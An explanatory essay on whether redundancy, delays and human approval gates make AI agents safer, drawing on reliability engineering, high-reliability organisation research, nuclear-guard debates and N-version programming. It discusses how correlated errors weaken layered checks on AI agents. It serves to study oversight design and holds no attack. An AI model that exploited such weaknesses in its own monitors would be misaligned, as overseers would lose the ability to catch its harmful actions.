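# Do deliberate slowness and redundancy make AI systems safer, or only less capable?

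## How redundancy, delay and ambiguity are meant to prevent failures

Engineers often protect a dangerous system by adding something it does not need to do its ordinary work. An airliner carries more engines than it needs to stay in the air, a stock exchange can halt trading, and a bank may want a second signature on a large payment. AI developers have adopted similar safeguards. They have one model check another, make software wait before it deletes a file, and require a person to approve the actions proposed by an agent, which is an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands, over many steps towards a goal. Some also want AI systems to stay unsure about what their users want, so that the systems ask before acting. All of these safeguards take time, cost money or reduce how much useful work gets done, and people disagree about how much safety they add.

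Some writers see friction itself as the safeguard. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, calls it "a pillar of democracy" because slow procedures force people to deliberate and restrain those in power. He grants that some friction only does harm, such as the language barriers that keep citizens from public services, and he welcomes translation tools that lower them. SIGOPS's *Slow Software*, an essay from a society of operating-systems researchers, argues for slowness on engineering grounds. Software on which many other programs rely used to take a long time to build, which gave people time to think. With AI coding tools, a programmer can now change a storage system as quickly as any other code, and a mistake there takes down everything that depends on it. The essay proposes bringing back slowness for critical infrastructure while keeping work on prototypes and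 test scripts fast.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, stresses that too much oversight uses up the time delegation was supposed to save, and that frequent or hurried approval requests can make reviews worse. Yet it still calls for human review of high-stakes or irreversible actions, and advocates of friction likewise want it only in some places. The disagreement is over how much friction to add and where, which is partly a quantitative question.

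### The safeguards

Redundancy means having more than one component, person or model do the same job, so that the whole keeps working if one fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result most of them gave, so that the system could be more reliable than its parts.

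A deliberate delay gives a person or program time to check an action before it takes effect. Without that check, the delay does little, because a harmful action still causes harm later. Waiting must also be safe, which is usually true when the action is deleting a file but often false for a car in moving traffic.

A system has a human in the loop when a person must review or approve an action before it happens. An approval gate holds the action until a person or a program allows it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and a gate belongs between the last two. Few designers send every action to a human. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows low-risk actions automatically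 and sends the rest to a person. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an agent that works under a user's supervision and uses a language model to decide which actions need approval. The model is instructed to require approval before anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and also whenever it is unsure. Requiring approval when the model is unsure interrupts the user more often, with the aim of missing fewer harmful actions.

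Ambiguity has two senses here, and only one of them is a safeguard. The first is goal uncertainty, in which a system remains unsure what its user wants, which can lead it to ask or defer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models such a system mathematically, and in that model asking is worthwhile when the harm it avoids, minus the burden of oversight, exceeds the burden of the question. The second is an unclear instruction, such as when a user says "clean up the old files" without saying which. This causes failures unless the system notices and asks, and the question then takes up somebody's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out when an agent should stop searching for the missing information and ask a human. In one numerical example, the agent asks at once if the burden of submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after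 three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each let through 10% of harmful actions, and either can stop an action. If the checks are independent, meaning that a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely, 1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. Downer explains that the same multiplication lets engineers claim reliability figures that no laboratory could confirm by testing. If a part fails once in 10,000 periods of use, a pair of independent copies would fail once in 100 million.

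Real components share weaknesses. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747, which the industry had considered practically impossible. The two guidance computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket ran the same software, and in 1996 the same oversized number shut both down. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes several redundant components fail together.

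The usual way of allowing for it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, set it out, the model splits a component's failures into an independent part and a shared part, and β is the shared fraction. When a shared failure occurs, every component fails at once. Fleming's model concerns the failure rates of hardware, but it carries over to misses. If each check misses a fraction p of harmful actions, the pair misses about

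((1 − β) × p)² + β × p.

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.3, this is (0.7 × 0.1)² + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0049 + 0.03, or about 3.5%. The second check removes nearly two thirds of the misses, but the remaining rate is three and a half times the 1% expected if the checks were independent. Most of it comes from the shared term, which more checks of the same kind would not reduce, so a third would lower the rate only to about 3.0%.

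β depends on what the components have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared design, software, staff, procedures and location among the things that make components fail together. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and the valves or switches that the logic units control. The worst possible score on another checklist is 30%, a value that may be less extreme for AI. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that models which write, defend and test software can share training data, base model, alignment procedure and tools. Ghanem adds that buying from a second vendor removes only some of the overlap, because vendors train on much the same public text.

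Two checks can also fail together when neither has broken, because some cases are hard for both. Ghanem uses a result that Eckhardt and Lee derived for software: the chance that both checks fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between them, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both. Suppose four fifths of harmful actions are easy, so that each check misses 2% of them, and one fifth are hard, so that each misses 42%. Each check then misses 10% on average, and if their errors were independent overall, both would miss 1% of cases. In fact both miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, even though the two checks are independent within each group. Errors that coincide more often than independence would predict are called correlated errors. Ghanem proposes measuring them as the ratio of the observed joint failure rate to the predicted one, here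 3.6 to 1, and stresses that this ratio describes a pair of checkers, never a single one. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore call multiplying failure probabilities "simplistic" for AI. They accept that varied components usually do better than a single one. But very small failure figures depend on the components failing independently, and they argue that nobody can feasibly validate this, because the situations that defeat one perception system may be "just plain hard to interpret" for all of them.

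In von Neumann's majority vote, three checks vote and at least two of them decide the action. If each check is independently wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong when exactly two are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three are, with probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1 that is 2.8%, worse than the 1% from two independent checks that can each veto the action. Voting also helps only when each check is right more than half the time. At p = 0.6, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. The system also needs a part to count the votes, and Downer points out that this managing part cannot have endless backups of its own.

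### What it costs in false stops

Voting among checks can reduce false stops, in which a check blocks or delays a harmless action. If two independent checks each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions, and either can stop an action alone, together they wrongly stop 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). With three such checks, requiring two to agree before stopping an action lowers this to about 0.7%.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed, independent checks | Harmful actions missed, β = 0.3 | Harmless actions stopped, independent checks |
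|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Two checks, either can stop | 1% | 3.5% | 9.75% |
| Three checks, two must agree | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

Industrial safety systems have long faced this trade-off. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand show that when any one of n sensors can shut down a plant, sensor faults cause false shutdowns n times as often as with a single sensor: "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". False shutdowns reduce production, and repeated false alarms make operators lose confidence in the alarm. A false activation can also be dangerous in itself, as when an airbag inflates in a moving car.

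An agent's chance of being wrongly stopped grows with the number of steps in its task. If a task has 20 harmless steps and a single check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping each one, 64% of such tasks will be stopped at least once. With the two-check arrangement, the figure is 87%.

Adding a component can also add new ways to fail. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Having four engines instead of two makes it far less likely that all will stop, but doubles the number that could explode. With these deliberately absurd figures, the chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

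Designers can reduce the disruption and expense of shutdowns by arranging safeguards in layers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which a middle system steers the reactor back within safe limits before a final system has to shut it down. The case for the plant's safety rests on the shutdown system, so the middle one only needs to be good enough to make shutdowns rare. They suggest the same arrangement for machines that rely on AI.

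### When an approval gate is worth having

These quantities combine into a break-even condition. Averaged over every action that a system proposes, a gate is worth having if

harmful share × catch rate × cost of harm > cost of delay + cost of false stops.

The catch rate is the fraction of harmful actions that the gate stops, or one minus its miss rate.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful and would each cost $2,000 to put right. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful actions saves $8,000. Each review takes two minutes of a person's time at $1 a minute, so the delay costs $2,000. The reviewer also wrongly stops 5% of the 995 harmless actions, at $20 each, which adds about $1,000. After these costs, the review saves about $5,000.

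This conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rates. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the saving drops to $1,600 and the gate costs more than it saves. The same happens if the catch rate falls below 30%, which is possible because people who must approve many mostly harmless actions review each one less carefully (approval fatigue). Reviewing fewer actions can increase the net gain if they are chosen well. Suppose a simple rule selects 100 of the 1,000 actions for review, including four of the five harmful ones. The reviewer now prevents $6,400 of harm at a cost of about $300, so the net gain rises from $5,000 to $6,100, even though one harmful action is no longer reviewed.

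*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to review a single item, such as a figure that software has read from a bank statement or invoice. Let q be the probability that the item is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of review and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the item without review has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is better only when q < 1 − r − c/L. With L at $2,000, c at $3 and r at 0.1%, the threshold is 99.75%. Review is then worthwhile for an item that is 99.5% likely to be right but wastes money on one that is 99.9% likely. The threshold drops if the loss is smaller or the reviewer misses more errors, so one confidence cut-off cannot suit every kind of action.

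In both calculations, a reviewer is always available. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds a time limit: the number of items multiplied by the minutes each proper review takes must not exceed the minutes reviewers have. The 1,000 reviews above need 33 hours. In an eight-hour day, one person can properly review about a quarter of the items or rush through them all. Either way, the share of errors detected falls, and the organisation may not notice because it learns mainly from the errors it detects.

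### Reliability and safety

Every formula so far assumes that each check uses a correct definition of harm. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of harm, and a system can have either without the other. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, illustrate the difference with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which is normal for legs of that kind. As its specification required, the software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The probe crashed even though the legs and software had both performed correctly. A second computer running to the same specification would also have interpreted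 the signals as a touchdown.

Redundancy therefore works best against random breakdowns and worst against a mistaken idea of what the system should do. Dulac and colleagues make this point in response to research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Some scholars cite these organisations as proof that redundancy works. For AI agents, mistaken ideas may be the more common problem, since people don't write full specifications for requests such as "clean up the old files".

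The two properties can also conflict. A train that halts when its signalling fails has stopped doing its job without hurting anyone, and Bloomfield and Rushby class this as a safe failure. Many approval gates and pauses work the same way, by turning a possible accident into a stoppage. That works where a stoppage is harmless, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop.

### What a fair test would measure

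A fair test would run the same work with and without the safeguard and count harmful failures and useful work completed. The difference in useful work, speed or accuracy is the capability lost to the safeguard. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), a paper on when people should prefer an agent to a chat assistant, adds up the costs of time, expected failure and friction for each task. By that method, a safeguard that adds $3 to the cost of every task, where a failure costs $2,000, must prevent at least one failure in about 670 tasks to break even.

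Accuracy alone doesn't always show how much capability is lost in making a system reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports the READY evaluation, in which two AI systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Rare harms are harder to count. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. Few organisations have that many, so some testers plant errors and see how many the reviewer finds. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planted errors can make a reviewer look better than it is. In the paper's own experiment, a pipeline with a reviewing model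 cost 2.2 times as much as the model Sonnet working alone and took 3.2 times as long. The researchers audited 140 briefs and found no errors, which put the error rate below about 2.1%. They concluded that, given the stakes, the review could have been skipped. For work in which one error in 100 would be a disaster, 140 clean briefs would be too few to justify skipping it.

The people in the test must also be free to change their behaviour, because a backup can encourage risks that nobody would take without it. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which managers approved for launch in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint in the booster rockets had a second rubber seal. The first seal failed, which led the second to fail too.

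## Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons: the dispute over high-reliability organisations

The research that Dulac and colleagues criticise began in 1984, when three scholars at the University of California, Berkeley, started to study organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents. Todd La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine pilot, Karlene Roberts a psychologist and Gene Rochlin a physicist. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte arranged for them to do fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers. They also studied air traffic control and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility.

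Earlier studies had generally concluded that most organisations of this kind would fail spectacularly at some point, and a carrier seemed especially likely to. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe aircraft taking off and landing on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Half the ship's officers leave every year, and almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months. Yet the researchers found that the ships performed very well, and attributed much of this to redundancy.

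### How a carrier deck catches errors

A landing aircraft catches a steel cable with a hook under its tail, and machinery called arresting gear brings it to a stop. Crew members must set each of four arresting engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can pull the hook out of the plane, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck.

Several checks guard against a wrong setting, which could cause the loss of an aircraft. Separate teams set the four engines by hand in different compartments, so a slip by one team affects only one engine. The control tower and the officer who guides pilots in both repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be monitoring the same communications net. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners listen for departures from the routine rather than following every word,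 and react almost at once. Because they know one another's jobs, they can recognise errors in each other's work. A mistake from the tower could still make all four engines wrong, so the Navy has further independent cross-checks there.

In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the USS Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million arresting-gear settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. That record alone is compatible with a true rate of such losses of up to about three in a million settings. Experienced crew members thought that six or seven had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million.

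Both figures count only the errors that got past every check. The Navy did not record settings that someone corrected in time, so the researchers could not say how often the first team was wrong or how many errors the listeners caught. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes a similar gap in medical clinics. When a second barrier prevents an accident, staff rarely notice that the first one failed, and both barriers can deteriorate until an accident happens.

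Authority on the deck also does not simply follow rank. Even the most junior sailor there who sees a danger can, and must, suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often praise one publicly for being right. Sailors therefore have little to lose by stopping flights unnecessarily, which makes them less likely to let a real danger pass. Officers plan the next day's flights by arguing with one another, each resisting demands that would endanger their own unit, and a senior officer decides only when they cannot agree.

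A ship has no room for spare departments, so the backups are mostly people with other jobs. Most officers and many senior enlisted sailors can do several tasks besides their own, and some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over from another. In the centre that directs combat, a number of people are "just watching" their colleagues. The Navy's material reserves are less clearly good for safety. A carrier takes as many aircraft and spare parts as it can so that it can keep fighting after losses and breakdowns, but this crowds the deck. Rochlin and colleagues write that a lighter load would make moving aircraft considerably less dangerous. One of them, practising on the ship's model of the deck, jammed it so badly that the crew of a real deck would have had to push an aircraft overboard to clear it.

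### Fast operations and slow preparation

Little of this reliability came from working slowly. On a busy day the crew makes 600 to 1,000 settings for roughly 150 to 250 landings, and events on the deck can happen too quickly for anyone to consult the chain of command. Air traffic controllers, by comparison, keep aircraft five miles apart under fixed rules designed to err on the side of safety.

The slow part comes before deployment. After a refit, a crew spends many weeks qualifying the deck to handle single aircraft, and many more working up to crowded conditions. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose preparation the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. Its crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean, and the researchers judged the risks to people and equipment to be visibly higher. This is a single case without measured accident rates, but it suggests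 that operating both fast and safely depends on long training, much of it at sea.

Training is continuous because new people keep arriving. All but the most junior sailors are teaching one job while learning another. The researchers think this turnover helps because newcomers question procedures that a settled crew would stop noticing. But they also saw useful improvements disappear when the people who made them moved on.

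### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a much gloomier conclusion after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misunderstood a small local fault and it grew into a crisis. His normal accident theory depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, and that people should not build one if an accident would be catastrophic.

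On this theory, a safeguard can make matters worse because it adds parts and therefore interactions. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains, the reactor's designers worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction, so they installed zirconium-lined metal guides to spread the fuel out. In 1966 a piece of the zirconium broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

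The theory is hard to test. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as more loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from its accident record, which would make the argument circular. Near misses don't settle the matter either, because they can be taken as evidence of luck or of good defences. The political scientist Scott Sagan documented many near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons, and Downer cites his finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems nearly started nuclear wars.

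### Three ways that redundancy can backfire

Sagan later turned to redundancy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

The extra guards may introduce a common-cause failure, because any of them might be working with the attackers and one insider can defeat the rest. If one guard in 100 would help attackers, a force of five has a 4.9% chance of including one, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the damage an insider does also depends on the size of the force. Against three attackers, one traitor is a serious problem in a force of five but should make little difference in a force of 20. A larger force can also require two people for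 every critical task, as the handlers of nuclear weapons already do. The two men later worked together on the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That is a good reason to watch the guards, but it does not show that thefts rise when a site hires more of them.

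Guards, unlike engines, can know that they have backups, and they may also do less because they expect others to do the job. Sagan calls this social shirking. His clearest nuclear case came after the 2004 paper. In August 2007, as he recounts in The American Scholar, airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber in North Dakota, and its pilots flew them to Louisiana. Nobody had checked what kind of missiles they were, because everyone assumed that someone else would. The plane stood on runways for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

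Lastly, a backup may encourage people to take more risk (overcompensation). Sagan mentions producing more nuclear energy as a possible example, but his detailed case is the Challenger launch. According to the extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, first supported a postponement, and all four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead thinks the managers were following rules that had gradually come to allow abnormal risks. Sagan objects that this does not explain why nobody asked for a few more hours, when warmer weather was expected that afternoon. The managers' recollections support him, though one launch can't show how often backups have this effect.

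Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds his own argument that conscientious workers defeat safeguards that stop them from getting work done, for example by propping open locked doors and writing down long passwords. He also suspects that reviewers may have shirked on NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Fewer reviewers might have been more careful, as he supposes, but they might also have missed the fault.

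### How quickly do extra guards stop helping?

Sagan's argument about shirking depends on how much each person's effort falls. In his model, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If the guards act independently and one success is enough, n guards who each have a chance e of stopping the attack have a combined chance of 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Two guards at 60% each have an 84% chance, and five at 15% each have a 56% chance. With six guards, each guard's chance falls to zero, and so does the combined chance.

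Bunn, a nuclear-security researcher at Harvard, changed one assumption. Instead of subtracting 15 points for each added guard, he multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and in a milder version by 0.95. The formula above then gives these results:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
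| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Guards shirk in all three versions, but a small force becomes useless only in Sagan's. Bunn finds the multiplicative versions more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run those sites evidently don't think effectiveness collapses after a handful of guards. He adds that guards might even try harder in a larger force. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, whereas a larger force might stay and fight.

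Other critics question whether guards are redundant at all. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, reports that the engineer George Apostolakis objected that one guard may not be able to do the whole job. If it takes ten people to repel an attack, the first ten are not backups for one another. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues more generally that an earlier article in the same journal overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan identifies that article as Sagan's.

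Ghaffarzadegan then simulated a growing guard force. Insider threats made the expansion backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the expansion backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The result depends heavily on the assumption that managers' capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while the force grows. The insider effect should be weaker in an organisation that expanded supervision along with recruitment.

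No public data could settle these disagreements in 2004. Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with laser weapons, but warned that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford's CISAC research centre, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work existed.

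Several practices on a carrier deck discourage shirking, which would otherwise be likely there too because a dozen people monitor one communications net. The listeners understand the task and have a duty to intervene, and officers benefit when the whole unit performs well. The listeners also follow hundreds of settings on a busy day, whereas nuclear guards wait for an attack that almost never comes. The carrier studies cannot show which of these differences matters most.

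### How hard a test were the carriers?

Dulac and colleagues argue that the Berkeley group never really tested Perrow's theory, because the group studied loosely coupled systems. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers, and the space between aircraft gives them time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay, divert or cancel flights when conditions are bad. If the critics are right, slowness did contribute to the carriers' safety, because the crew worked fast but could usually wait when something looked wrong.

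The critics also quote a 1991 paper in which La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that such organisations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". NASA had no such knowledge of the space shuttle. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components in its most critical category, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing flights despite an unresolved problem. Engineers had known for two decades that foam fell from the fuel tank at launch but still did not fully understand why. Overlapping checks are much less useful when none of the checkers knows what a dangerous condition looks like.

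The carriers were perhaps not so well understood. Rochlin and colleagues write that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task and its place in the sequence, and that crews had learned to operate jets and angled decks largely by trial and error at sea. Dulac and colleagues answer that there were only a few such technical changes in nearly 75 years. Part of the disagreement comes from loose definitions. The Berkeley group describes carriers as tightly coupled and under severe time pressure, while its critics call them loosely coupled, and neither side measures coupling.

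The two sides also disagree about goals. La Porte and Consolini reported that leaders of these organisations put both safety and performance first, and that everyone agreed on this. Dulac and colleagues reply that agreement is easy on a peacetime carrier, whose main task is to launch and land aircraft safely, and much harder in a war or in a company with deadlines. They found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and in combat. One of the cases they cite instead, the grounding of the Enterprise, is weak evidence about combat. Rochlin and colleagues report that the ship hit a rock off San Diego, possibly in part because of a difficult exercise.

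Even a well-run set of checks may be the wrong remedy. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive safety measures, and prefer to remove the hazard. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or use connectors that fit together in only one way, which leaves less for a second person to inspect. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, also looks for causes that arose long before the operators' shift. Its cases include a Navy ship's accidental destruction of an Iranian airliner and the Patriot missile strikes on friendly forces in 2003. In each, it finds that procurement officials and contractors had made software choices that made the operators likely to fail.

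High-reliability researchers have since conceded some of these points. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the field, acknowledges that the original studies examined parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. It also suggests that some procedures may have outlived their purpose. It compares them to a step in an artillery drill that nobody could explain until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as the point when soldiers had held the horses. Some redundancy may likewise take time without preventing failures.

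The choice of cases weakens the evidence further. The Berkeley group picked organisations for their good records, so it could not see whether others with just as many checks had failed. Rochlin and colleagues said at the time that their comparisons with other organisations were far from complete. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would pass. They would compare accident rates for a given activity over a given period, and they write that carrier landings are relatively dangerous by that measure.

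Carriers have become safer. Flight Safety Australia gives US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these totals cover all naval aircraft and aren't adjusted for the number of flights. The Navy also introduced angled decks and better landing aids over the same decades, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from people watching one another.

### Why independence is a matter of judgement

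Carriers have a long record of landings, but Downer's study of aviation deals with failures so rare that experience provides almost no guide. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that each safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. One unit running continuously would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, and 1,000 units together would take more than a century.

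Engineers avoid the wait by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. They could check this by testing two parts together and counting joint failures, but confirming a joint rate of one in a billion hours would again take about a billion hours of testing. In practice, experts judge whether the parts are independent enough, and regulators decide whether to accept that judgement.

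Such judgements have been wrong even when designers had considered the danger. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid. They drew on power sources of different designs, and the makers had tried to protect the aircraft from shrapnel. In 1989 one DC-10's tail engine exploded, and fragments cut all three systems. The industry had thought this impossible, so it had not trained crews for it. Backups can also fail while idle. In 1995 the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve part did so little work that it could break without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft with no backup for long periods.

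Human checkers raise the same difficulty. The review of accident models gives the example of a clinic where a second physicist checks each radiation treatment plan. If the clinic is overloaded, both physicists are short of time and may overlook the same critical item.

The problem is most acute for nuclear weapons. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, lists the usual American requirements. The chance of accidental nuclear detonation must be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and less than one in a million for each exposure to abnormal conditions. The carrier crews could estimate their rate of disastrous settings from the six or seven that had happened, but nobody can wait for that many accidental detonations. Confidence in the weapons therefore has to come from analysis and from the belief that their safeguards will not fail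 together.

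## Several versions of the same program, written by people and by language models

Researchers can run dozens of small programs on a million inputs and count how often several fail at once, whereas nobody can test a nuclear weapon's safeguards for long enough to see whether they fail together. Such tests also matter more for software than for hardware. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundant hardware works well because physical wear makes parts fail independently. Nothing guarantees that mistakes in programs are independent, and two computers that run the same program, like those on the Ariane 5 rocket, share every mistake in it.

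In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program to the same specification (a description of what it must do) without talking to one another. A computer then runs all the versions and accepts the output that most of them give. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s. Its supporters hoped the vote would also save money on testing, and someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

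By the mid-1980s, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. In Gothenburg, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. These responses to disagreement were safe, but neither system could detect a mistake that both programs made.

### The experiment of 1986

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, ran the first large experiment to test whether such programs fail independently. (Leveson later became a critic of high-reliability research.) *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the results for 27 programs written by students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine.

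Each program was part of an imaginary missile defence. It had to check up to 100 radar echoes against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but not one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong.

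The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average one failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions failed independently by using these individual failure rates to predict joint failures. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance under independence that no version fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of pᵢP₀/(1 − pᵢ) over all versions. The chance of a joint failure, in which two or more fail, is 1 − P₀ − P₁. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software blog post, this gives 127 joint failures over a million inputs. The programs produced 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with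 99% confidence.

Some pairs of programs often failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. Two of the million inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

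An unclear specification could also have caused shared mistakes, but Knight and Leveson had corrected theirs after problems in an earlier experiment, and they believed none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or omission in it. They suspected that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts were hardest. Another possible explanation was that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

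### The critics and the reply

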